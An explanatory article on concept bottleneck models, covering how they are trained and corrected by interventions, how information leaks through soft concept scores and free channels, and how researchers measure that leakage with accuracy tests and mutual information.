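# Concept leakage and free channels in concept bottleneck models

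## Concept bottleneck models and what their named concepts promise

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a list of concepts that people have named, such as whether the bird in a photograph has a hooked beak, and then predicts the answer, such as the bird's species, from that list. In the basic design, the photograph can affect the answer only through the list, which is why the list is called a bottleneck. An ordinary image network goes from pixels to species through thousands of unnamed internal numbers.

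Researchers had built such models for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks and gave it its current name. The models are attractive because a user can read the concepts to see why the model gave its answer, and can change a concept to see whether the answer changes. Both uses assume that a score labelled "hooked beak" reflects whether the bird has a hooked beak, and that the answer depends on that score.

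### Two parts, two losses, three ways to train

The concept predictor maps the input to one score per concept, and the task predictor maps those scores to the task label. Training them requires examples labeled with both the concepts and the task, but at test time the model takes only the input. Koh and colleagues convert an existing network by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and adding a concept loss, which penalizes the gap between each unit's prediction and the true concept. A task loss penalizes the gap between the predicted and true task labels.

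In independent training, the concept predictor learns from inputs and true concept labels, while the task predictor learns from true concept labels and task labels. The two are combined only at test time. Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, then trains the task predictor on its outputs, including its mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept losses, where the developer chooses the weight λ. The task loss then also affects the concept predictor, whose scores can shift towards whatever improves the task prediction. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows very large, and approaches ordinary network training, in which concept labels have no effect, as λ goes to zero.

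Koh and colleagues tried all three on two datasets. The first, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, has 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The task label was a four-level grade of arthritis severity, and radiologists had graded ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second, CUB, is the field's standard dataset and has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They used 112 of its yes/no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Many later papers also use CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labelled with 40 yes/no attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses.

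| Training | What the task predictor learns from | Knee X-rays: typical error in grade (RMSE, scale 0–3) | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Predicted concepts | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Predicted concepts that adapt to the task | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee task. On the bird task it lowered accuracy by more than six points, and joint training recovered most of that loss. Koh and colleagues attribute the recovery to the joint model's freedom to modify its concepts to suit the task. The gain could come from better image features, or from concept scores that carry information beyond the concepts they name. Concept error, which was 3.1% for the joint model and 3.4% for the other two, does not distinguish between these explanations.

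Individual annotations in the CUB bird dataset are noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, point out that some photographs therefore have labels for features that aren't visible in them, such as a striped breast on a bird photographed from behind. A concept predictor that gets such a label right has inferred it from something other than the feature itself.

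### Soft concepts, hard concepts and interventions

A concept can be passed to the task predictor as a hard yes/no value or as a soft value, which is a probability or some other real number. Koh and colleagues used logits in their sequential and joint bird models. Logits are unbounded scores that the sigmoid function turns into probabilities. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) noted in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that most work at the time used soft concepts. Soft concepts can represent uncertainty, and they let gradients through during training, whereas a yes/no threshold blocks them. But a real number can hold more than one yes/no fact, so soft concepts allow leakage, meaning information in a concept's representation that the true concept label does not contain.

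Suppose a model has graded a knee as severe, and its concept list includes a bone spur. A radiologist reviewing the X-ray recognises the "spur" as an image artefact. She sets that concept to its true value, leaves the others alone, and runs the task predictor again on the corrected list. This correction, called an intervention, changes a value inside the model and implies nothing about causes in the patient's knee. For example, Koh and colleagues note that swelling might accompany arthritis without causing it, yet correcting the model's predicted value for swelling could still improve the grade.

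A hard concept can be corrected by replacing it with its true value. Logits are harder to correct because no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly one, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of that concept's training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". When they fed the task predictor probabilities instead of logits, interventions worked better, but error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) raise a more basic problem. If a score may hold information beyond its concept, the concept's true value does not determine what the score should be.

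In the knee experiment, Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist by copying true concept values from the dataset, always in the same order. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, which makes sense because its task predictor had learned from true values. A joint model with a small λ instead had slightly higher error when it received the true concepts. This model lacked what is usually called intervenability, the extent to which task accuracy rises as more concepts are corrected. Koh and colleagues concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy together do not determine how well a model will respond to interventions.

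In a harder test with real users, Bogani and colleagues ran two studies with 705 people in total. Participants sorted either emails into fraudulent and legitimate or sparrows into two species, and some had help from a six-concept model. In the sparrow study, people who could edit concepts changed wrong ones 33% of the time and right ones 5% of the time, so they were mostly using the feature as intended. They classified 88% of birds correctly when they intervened and 79% when they did not. In the email study, where the concepts were vaguer (such as "time pressure"), the figures were 82% and 83%. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because people chose when to intervene. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. In the sparrow study, people with editable concepts classified 83% of birds correctly, against 79% for people who saw only the predicted label, a difference well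 within chance. In both studies, about a third of the people who could correct concepts never did.

### What a list of concepts leaves out

Even perfect concept scores may not be enough to determine the label. In a small example adapted from Mahinpei and colleagues, an input has three attributes, each present or absent with equal probability and independently of the others. The label is yes if at least two attributes are present and no otherwise. The developer has named only the first two attributes.

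Now consider someone who knows the true values of the two named attributes and nothing else. In a quarter of cases both are present and the label is certainly yes. In another quarter both are absent and the label is certainly no. In the remaining half they disagree, the third attribute decides, and the best available guess is a coin toss. Accuracy therefore tops out at 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75%. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network on these two true values and got 75%. (Their appendix puts the maximum at about 83%, which is a slip. That number is the share of *attributes* one would get right by knowing two and guessing the third; the share of *labels* is lower.)

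Accuracy depends on the score cutoff used to separate yes from no. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the scores rank the cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen yes-case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen no-case, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the best score is the probability that the label is yes given the two named attributes, which is 1, 1/2 or 0. Half of the yes-cases score 1 and half score 1/2, while half of the no-cases score 1/2 and half score 0. A yes-case and a no-case tie only if both score 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise the yes-case scores higher, so the AUC is 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.875.

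Mutual information measures the same shortfall without reference to any particular predictor. The mutual information between a label Y and concepts C, written I(Y;C), is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if they are independent. The majority label is equally likely to be yes or no, so it starts with one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the two named attributes removes all the uncertainty in half the cases and none in the other half, so I(Y;C) is half a bit, and half a bit remains unexplained.

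The conditional version, I(Y;X|C), measures the information that the input X adds about the label Y once the true concepts C are known. If the concepts contain no information about the label beyond what is in the input, it equals I(Y;X) − I(Y;C) by the chain rule of mutual information. In the example, the input shows all three attributes and fully determines the label, so I(Y;X|C) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. It is never negative, a standard property that *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) also uses. A concept set is complete if I(Y;X|C) is zero and incomplete otherwise. Because the definition uses true concept labels, incompleteness depends on the data and the choice of named concepts, and training cannot remove it.

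*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept sets are usually incomplete in practice, because annotation is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need. A model whose list of animal attributes omits "scales" will struggle with reptiles, however good the rest of the list is. Generating concepts automatically with language and vision models helps, but the resulting models still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks, which Espinosa Zarlenga takes as a sign that their concept sets are also incomplete.

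For the majority task, this means that a model using only the two named attributes cannot exceed 75% accuracy, even if both are corrected by hand. A model that does exceed 75%, beyond sampling luck, must be getting information about the third attribute. That information may come through leakage in the two named scores or through a free channel, an unlabelled path from the input to the task predictor. Koh and colleagues suggested such a path as a remedy for incomplete concepts, but warned that it might also carry information about the named concepts. The extra information is detectable in the majority task because the ceiling is known. Nobody knows the ceiling for the knee and bird tasks, so high accuracy there could come from good concepts or from information outside them.

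### Match, surplus and dependence

Three questions about a concept's score are easy to confuse: whether the score matches its concept, whether it also encodes other information, and whether the prediction depends on the concept.

Concept accuracy measures match. Task accuracy is a poor stand-in for it, as Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They replaced learned concepts with meaningless random projections of a network's internal activations, and the models still reached competitive accuracy. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also warns that good task performance does not imply that a model detects its concepts correctly.

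A concept score can match its concept perfectly and still carry extra information. Almudévar and colleagues distinguish a representation that encodes *all* of a concept from one that encodes *only* that concept, and observe that standard training enforces only the first property. In the extreme case, a single concept's representation could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept loss, as long as the concept can be predicted from it.

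Whether a prediction depends on the named concepts is a separate question. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, call a prediction "representation interpretable" if it derives only from units of information that people can interpret. They describe a model that fails this test badly because its task predictor uses only an extra, unlabelled neuron that encodes the class label. If that neuron were added to the majority example, the two named scores could be correct and carry no extra information, and an explanation could list them next to the answer, yet flipping both would not change the prediction.

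An explanation is faithful if the concepts it cites are those the prediction depends on. A basic bottleneck with no free channel doesn't guarantee this, even though every prediction goes through the named scores. If the prediction depends on information about the third attribute that has leaked into the first attribute's score, citing the first attribute gives the wrong reason. Debot and Marra therefore count basic bottleneck models as fully representation interpretable only on the assumption that their developers have dealt with leakage. Interventions offer a partial check, and Espinosa Zarlenga regards intervenability as an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts properly. If accuracy rises as a user corrects concepts, those concepts influence the prediction, though other information may also influence it.

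The literature does not use the word "faithful" consistently. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept predictor faithful if its scores match the true concepts as closely as possible on the task's data. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a method for building bottlenecks that imitate an existing "teacher" network, faithfulness means agreement with the teacher, so a faithful bottleneck reproduces any shortcut the teacher relies on. A model could meet either standard and still report concepts that played no part in its answer.

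## How a concept's score carries information the concept does not contain

Two photographs might both count as "no" for a hooked beak, one with a soft score of 0.02 and the other with 0.12, but the basic design lets the task predictor treat them differently. Whether this matters depends on what the difference in scores reflects.

### A probability records a distance

In the simplest concept predictor, the logit is a weighted sum of the input's features, w·x + b. The decision surface is the set of inputs where this sum is zero and the probability is one half. An input's logit equals its signed distance from that surface multiplied by the length of w. The sigmoid maps different logits to different probabilities, so anyone who has the probability can work back to the distance. The concept depends only on which side of the surface the input is on.

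Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a small dataset that shows the consequence. Its points form four clusters, centred at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is "yes" for the upper two clusters, while the task label alternates with height: no, yes, no, yes. Knowing the concept narrows a point down to two clusters with opposite labels, so it doesn't help predict the label. But if the concept's logit is twice the height, the clusters score about 0.02, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.98, and the task predictor only has to learn that scores near 0.12 and 0.98 mean "yes". In their experiment, task accuracy was 49.5% with hard concepts and 85.6% with soft ones.

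Mahinpei and colleagues had already found the effect in images. They trained and tested models on a subset of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with equal numbers of odd and even digits and no fours or fives. The task was to classify each digit as odd or even, and the two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5". The correct value of both concepts is "no" for every image, so a classifier that used the correct values would be right 50% of the time.

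They trained the model sequentially, so they did not use the parity labels to train the concept predictor, a network with two hidden layers of 128 units and a sigmoid output. The task predictor had the same design and took the concept predictor's two probabilities as input. The model classified 69% of test images correctly.

To find out where the extra 19 points came from, Mahinpei and colleagues looked at the first principal component of the images, the direction along which the data vary most. An image's position along this direction had a correlation of −0.72 with its "is 4" score and −0.67 with its "is 5" score. The two scores therefore carried approximate information about that position, which happens to predict parity with 86% accuracy on its own.

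It may seem strange that a predictor trained only on "no" has anything to pass on. Its scores should all be close to zero, but they are not all *equally* close. In a version of the cluster dataset where every point has the same concept value, Lockhart and colleagues note that the predictor places its boundary beyond all the points, whose distances from it still separate the task labels. Soft scores gave 98.1% accuracy there, against 47.4% for hard ones. They also reran the digit task and got 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones. (They give the missing digits as three and four, where the original experiment had four and five.)

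Leakage also occurs in less extreme set-ups. With all ten digits present, the true values of two digit concepts determine parity for about a fifth of the images, and guessing at random on the rest gives an expected accuracy of about 60%. Lockhart and colleagues measured 59.6% with hard concepts and 64.2% with soft ones.

The amount of information that leaks depends on engineering choices unrelated to the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues made a dataset with two features and three mutually exclusive concepts, whose true values predict the task label with 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model with soft concepts reached 95.9%, even though its concept predictor picked the right concept only 87% of the time. When they replaced the concept predictor's unbounded outputs with sigmoid probabilities, task accuracy fell to 89.5%. The data, concepts and task were the same in both cases, so neither figure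 measures how relevant the concepts are to the task.

### Joint training sends task information through the concepts

In sequential training, leakage is a by-product, because the concept predictor is not trained to encode the task label. Joint training encourages the predictor to encode the label, because the task loss also shapes the concept scores.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested this on the knee X-rays by shrinking the bottleneck to a single concept. One concept carries fairly little information about arthritis severity, so a model that relied on it alone should perform poorly. To estimate how poorly, they trained an "oracle" to predict the severity grade from the concept's true value. They compared the model with the oracle for each of the ten concepts, averaging over five training runs.

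| Model | Error with one concept (RMSE, lowest to highest of ten) | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle (true concept values) | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, and the choice of concept made little difference. For the tenth concept, the oracle's error was 0.80 and the joint model's was 0.44. The score meant to grade a single feature of the knee in effect carried a prediction of the overall grade. These results used the same concept weight λ as Koh and colleagues, and Margeloiu and colleagues expect a larger λ to keep the scores closer to their concepts.

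Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential models as performing about as well as the oracle. Their results are a little less reassuring, because the sequential model matched or beat the oracle on all ten concepts, by as much as 0.09. Given the parity experiment, one would expect a small, consistent advantage like this.

They also tested whether the models weight concepts as the oracle does. Using Integrated Gradients, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs, they estimated how much each concept contributed to each bird prediction. The sequential model's attributions had an R² of 0.47 with the oracle's (1 would be perfect agreement), and the joint model's had an R² of 0.24.

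The same techniques can produce a "saliency map", which shows the pixels that influenced a concept's score. For "wing pattern", the influential pixels covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour" they did not include the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar maps for photographs of sparrows, where models predicted features of bird parts that were not visible.

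The saliency maps are weaker evidence of leakage than the one-concept test because they look equally bad for independent models, in which the task loss cannot have influenced the concept predictor. A more likely cause is that the bird labels were set by majority vote, so a network can get "leg colour" right by recognising the species. Margeloiu and colleagues also warn that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

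### Enough concepts can rebuild the input

One soft score passes on roughly one coordinate of the input, so a hundred scores can pass on a hundred. Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether this requires the concepts to mean anything. They took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and cut the space of pixel values with random hyperplanes. Each hyperplane defined a "concept" that was true for images on one side and false for those on the other. They then trained a sequential model to tell even digits from odd ones.

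| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network working directly from the pixels reached 99%. Soft scores approached that figure, while hard scores levelled off at about 78%. The plateau may be partly due to how Mahinpei and colleagues drew the hyperplanes. All the coefficients were positive, so each concept mostly measured how much ink an image contains, and a hundred thresholds on that amount are not much more informative than fifty.

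Random concepts became a practical concern once developers stopped paying people to label images. Many recent models rely on CLIP, a network that turns images and text into embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers. CLIP was trained on 400 million image–text pairs to give an image and its description similar embeddings. A language model proposes the concepts, and the score for "a stove" is the similarity between the image's embedding and the embedding of the words "a stove". Apart from rescaling, this score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image's embedding, and the task predictor is usually a weighted sum of the concept scores.

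*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) analyzes how well such a model can do when its concept weights are random. Suppose the embedding has d dimensions and the model has k concepts. For any linear classifier on the embedding with weights w, the best task predictor can match the classifier's output with an average squared error of at most v(1 − k/d)‖w‖², where v is the embedding's largest variance in any direction. This bound falls linearly with k and reaches zero at k = d. For example, if a two-dimensional embedding (z₁, z₂) produces the scores z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, half their sum is z₁ and half their difference is z₂, so the task predictor can recover the whole embedding regardless of what the concepts are named.

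Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem. Two successive linear layers multiply out to a single linear layer, and with enough concepts the bottleneck no longer restricts what that layer can be. Their linear models exceeded 85% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet (a large photograph collection) whether the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. They propose putting a nonlinear step inside the concept predictor, which stops the two layers from collapsing into one. This doesn't by itself remove information from the scores, since the concept predictor in the parity experiment was also nonlinear and still leaked.

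*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) proves that if the classes are linearly separable in the embedding, on the order of d random concept vectors preserve the separation with high probability. In practice, far fewer are enough. The paper's embeddings had 512 dimensions, but 64 random dictionary phrases gave about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The paper also compares random phrases with sensible concepts that LaBo, another method, chose with a language model's help.

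| Dataset | Number of concepts | Random phrases | Sensible concepts (LaBo) | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |

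Meaningful concepts made a large difference only on the bird dataset. On the other four, a model with nonsense concepts would have reached most of the accuracy of a model with sensible ones.

To remedy this, Wang and Paschke arrange the classes in a tree and give each branching point its own small share of the concepts. Random concepts can then work at all m branching points only if there are on the order of m × d concepts in total. With this method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.5% with random phrases and 91.6% with sensible concepts. The gap was much smaller on TinyImageNet, at 64.9% and 70.8%.

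Srivastava and colleagues instead limit how many concepts each class may use. Their "number of effective concepts" is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class. They recommend comparing models at a value of five, which is also few enough for a person to read. At that value, with CLIP embeddings, random concepts scored 25.4% on the bird dataset and 18.0% on ImageNet, while their method, VLG-CBM, scored 60.4% and 59.7%.

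The limit also makes explanations more faithful to the model. People often explain a prediction by its five most important concepts and leave out the rest. When Srivastava and colleagues removed the other concepts from three earlier bird models that had no such limit, between 49% and 98% of the predictions changed. Only 0.12% changed for VLG-CBM, which was trained under the limit.

However, limiting the number of effective concepts does not guarantee that little information leaks. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced CLIP with a ResNet-18 network, random concepts reached 68.9% accuracy on the birds at the same limit of five, compared with 53.5% for an established method with real concepts and 75.8% for VLG-CBM. The limit can fail partly because it applies to each class separately, so training could pick the five most useful of the random baseline's 512 concepts for each species.

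A second weakness is how VLG-CBM gets its concept labels. An object detector searches each training image only for concepts that a language model has listed for that image's class. A "present" label therefore carries information about the image's class as well as its contents. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, identify this as a remaining source of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports that VLG-CBM largely avoided leakage on one dataset but scored 92% on the paper's leakage measure for CelebA.

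### Why uncorrelated scores can still share information

If scores carry information about one another's concepts, an obvious remedy is to make them uncorrelated. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduced a network layer that rescales and decorrelates its outputs, then rotates them so that chosen axes line up with known concepts.

Zero correlation rules out only a straight-line relationship. Suppose score A is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and score B is always A². Their correlation is zero because B is 1 both when A is 1 and when A is −1, and the two cases cancel. But A completely determines B, so their mutual information is 0.92 bits, all of B's uncertainty, and a flexible task predictor could recover B from A. Decorrelation also compares scores only with each other, so it doesn't prevent a score from encoding something outside the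 concept list, as "is 4" did with parity.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested whitening on the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to decide whether a digit is less than 4. They aligned one dimension with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left "is 3" out. They chose a training run that passed all the purity checks Chen and colleagues had used. A small network trained on any single dimension could still identify each of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy.

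The main reason is that each "dimension" in an image network is a grid of numbers, one per image region, and the purity checks reduce that grid to a single number. The 95% figure measures what the grids contain and probably overstates what this network could use. Only pooling steps and one linear layer followed the whitened layer, so most of the detail in the grids was lost before the final prediction. A network with more layers after the whitening could use that detail.

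### How far hard concepts help

The most direct defence against leakage is to round each score to yes or no, which discards the distance. Rounding brought performance on the parity task back to chance. A hard concept holds at most one bit, so k of them hold at most k bits. If a hard concept is always correct, it leaks nothing, because it is identical to the true label. A hard concept can therefore leak only through the pattern of its mistakes.

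Hard concepts predicted with high accuracy could still leak substantial information when the list is long. A yes/no concept with a 3% error rate can carry at most about 0.2 bits beyond its true value. Over the 112 concepts in the bird dataset, the total could be as high as 22 bits, while identifying one of 200 equally common species takes only 7.6. The 22 bits is an upper limit, and ordinary mistakes would carry far less.

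The random hyperplanes show a separate problem. Which side of a hyperplane an image falls on carries information about the digit, so the true labels are informative even though they don't correspond to anything a person would recognise. Mahinpei and colleagues treat the 78% accuracy of a hundred hard random concepts as a sign that hard concepts leak as well, and Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, call it hard leakage. But most of that accuracy is not leakage if leakage means information that the true concept label lacks. Neither hard values nor perfect concept accuracy can fix informative labels that people can't recognise, so the remedy has to come from choosing fewer and better concepts.

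Sun and colleagues fix in advance which concepts count towards which class, instead of training a task predictor. A class's score is the sum of the probabilities of its concepts. Fixing the concepts prevents the model from using "wheel" as evidence for a cat. But the class label now directly supervises the concept predictor, which adds new pressure during training for the concept scores to encode the class.

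Hard concepts can discard uncertainty that is useful for the task. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, one task label applies to the inputs whose concept is impossible to determine. A model can solve this task only if its concept scores can represent uncertainty, which yes-or-no values cannot do. Soft concepts scored 99.7% and hard ones 51.9%.

Their compromise is to run the concept predictor many times, switching off a random subset of its units each time, and average the yes/no answers. This reached 95.2% accuracy on the ambiguous dataset and stayed at 50.2% on the parity task. Averaging the probabilities instead brought the leak back and raised parity accuracy to 64.9%. The averaged votes are also numbers between 0 and 1, so they could still reveal an input's distance from the decision boundary if it is close enough for the votes to flip between runs, though this seems not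 to have mattered much in these tests.

Mahinpei and colleagues also suggest using soft scores as a diagnostic. If soft concepts predict the label much better than hard ones, the concept list may be irrelevant to the task or may need refining. In their example, shoppers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. "Is grapefruit" and "is apple" don't help predict sales, since about half of each fruit sells, but "is acidic grapefruit" and "is small apple" predict sales perfectly. A developer who saw a large gap between soft and hard accuracy would look for such subdivisions.

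### What follows for weights and for fairness

A simple task predictor is used so that people can read its weights. Suppose a model diagnoses Parkinson's disease from a wearable motion sensor and gives a large weight to the concept "increased tremor". Mahinpei and colleagues point out that this weight does not show that tremor predicts the disease, because it applies to the predicted score, which may be useful for whatever else it encodes about the sensor data. Testing whether tremor predicts the disease would require comparing true tremor labels with diagnoses. Weights can also mislead about relative importance. In the whitening experiment, "is 1" and "is 2" matter equally for deciding whether a digit is less than 4, but their weights were 0.874 and 0.056.

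Because of leakage, a bottleneck may also fail to screen out information a developer does not want used. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 20,792 photographs of people doing one of 200 activities, such as frying or pedalling. Its measure, bias amplification, is how well one can guess a person's gender from the activity the model predicts, minus how well one could guess it from the true activities after adding enough random errors to match the model's performance. A positive result means that the model's errors are correlated with gender.

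In the CLIP-based model, the bottleneck reduced bias amplification only from 8.68% to 8.19% compared with a classifier that used the CLIP embedding directly, and accuracy fell from 44.1% to 41.5%. The reduction in bias amplification was small even though most of the concepts were objects and places that seem unrelated to gender, such as "kettle" and "beach". Leakage could explain this, but so could the presence of some concepts that are real clues to gender, such as "necktie" and "blouse".

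A follow-up test gives clearer evidence of leakage. Tong and colleagues removed the 46 concepts that a language model rated as most gendered and retrained the task predictor, but bias did not improve. They suggest that the retrained weights drew on gender information in the remaining concepts. When they instead kept the original weights and set those 46 concepts to zero at test time, bias amplification fell by only 0.3 percentage points, and accuracy fell by about 0.6 points.

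Two other changes worked better. Keeping only the most strongly activated concepts for each image reduced bias amplification to 7.84%. Adding adversarial debiasing, which penalises the model when a second network can predict gender from its output, reduced it to 6.29%, 28% less than the classifier with no bottleneck. Accuracy was 42.7%. The penalty accounts for most of the reduction, and unlike the bottleneck, it requires gender labels for the training images. Applying the same penalty to the classifier with no bottleneck gave 7.21%, lower than either version of the bottleneck achieved without it.

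## Measuring leakage through the named concepts

The experiments so far detect leakage by its effects, such as accuracy above what the true concepts allow, or bias that survives the removal of gendered concepts. These effects often have another possible explanation. A more direct approach is to compare the information in a concept's score with the information in its true label.

### Leakage about the task and leakage between concepts

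Write Cᵢ for the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ for the representation that the model passes on for it, and Y for the task label. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms of leakage. Task leakage occurs when a concept's representation carries more information about the task label than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y)

Inter-concept leakage occurs when the representation carries more information about a different concept j than the true concept does:

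I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ), with i ≠ j

The right-hand sides set a baseline. Bone spurs are a sign of arthritis, so a bone-spur score should help predict the arthritis grade even without leakage. The score leaks only if it predicts the grade better than the spurs themselves do.

In the majority example, where the label is yes if at least two of three attributes are present, the first attribute alone gives 0.19 bits about the label. If its score also encodes the unnamed third attribute, the score reveals two attributes, which together give 0.5 bits, so the task leakage is 0.31 bits. If the score encodes the second attribute instead, the task leakage is again 0.31 bits. In that case there is also one bit of inter-concept leakage, because the attributes are independent and the first one's true value gives no information about the second.

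The gap between the two sides can hide leakage if the score is also inaccurate. By the chain rule of mutual information,

I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y) = I(Ĉᵢ;Y|Cᵢ) − I(Cᵢ;Y|Ĉᵢ)

The first term on the right is the information about the label that the score adds to the true concept, and the second is the information that the true concept would add to the score. Suppose the first attribute's score records only the third attribute. Both terms are then 0.31 bits, so the gap is zero, even though everything in the score comes from outside its concept. Concept accuracy would reveal the problem, since the score would match its concept only half the time.

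### Scores that track the response to interventions

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) turns these comparisons into two scores. The concepts-task leakage score measures how much more information about the label the learned concepts contain than the true concepts do. The interconcept leakage score compares the information shared by two learned concepts, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ), with the information shared by the two true ones, I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ).

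That second choice makes a difference in the parity experiment, where the true values of "is 4" and "is 5" never varied. No score could carry information about either value, so inter-concept leakage as defined above was zero. But the scores for the two concepts tracked the same direction in the images, so they carried information about each other, which a comparison of learned concepts can detect.

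Leakage in bits is hard to compare across tasks. A leak of 0.3 bits is 30% of the uncertainty in an evenly split yes/no label but only about 4% of the uncertainty over 200 equally common bird species. A score meant for several datasets therefore has to be divided by the relevant entropy.

Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from a finite sample using a nearest-neighbour method called KSG. For each example, the method finds the distance to its nearest neighbours measured on both variables together, then counts how many examples lie within that distance on each variable alone. These counts stay small if the variables are strongly related, because examples that are close on one are also close on the other. If the variables are unrelated, the counts are larger, because many examples are close on one variable but far apart on the other.

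The scores are near zero for models with hard concepts, as they should be, and they differ between models with equal accuracy. Parisini and colleagues report that, in a more demanding test, the scores strongly predict how models behave when a user corrects concepts. They also report that the scores outperform existing alternatives.

This makes the leakage scores useful for choosing between models, but it is weaker evidence that leakage *causes* models to respond badly to correction. For example, a smaller concept weight λ in joint training lets more task information into the concept scores and also fits the task predictor to values that true concepts never take. Either change could make interventions less effective.

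### Conditioning on all the true concepts

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid the cancelling problem by measuring only what the scores add. With Ĉ and C now standing for all the scores and all the true concepts together, their measure is

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

where H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts are known.

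They estimate each term with a classifier. One classifier predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true concepts and the scores together. For each classifier, they average the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct label, then subtract the second average from the first. In the majority example, the first average is 0.5 bits, because the two named attributes leave that much uncertainty about the label. If the third attribute has leaked into the scores, the second classifier can assign probability 1 to the correct label every time, so the second average is 0 and the leakage is 0.5 bits.

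The concept scores are computed from the input, so they cannot contain more information about the label than the input does. I(Y;Ĉ|C) is therefore at most I(Y;X|C), the quantity that defines incompleteness. If the concept set is complete, the measure is always zero, however much information each score contains about other concepts. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing the measure by I(Y;X|C) to get the share of the missing information that has leaked. In the majority example, this share is 100%.

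Because real classifiers are imperfect, each average overstates the true entropy, and by more when the classifier is worse. If the classifier that uses the scores is the worse of the two, the estimate is too low and can even be negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. Overconfidence inflates the averages especially badly. Giving the correct label a 1% chance adds 6.6 bits to the sum, compared with 3.3 bits for a 10% chance. Makonnen and colleagues therefore recalibrate the probabilities before taking logarithms.

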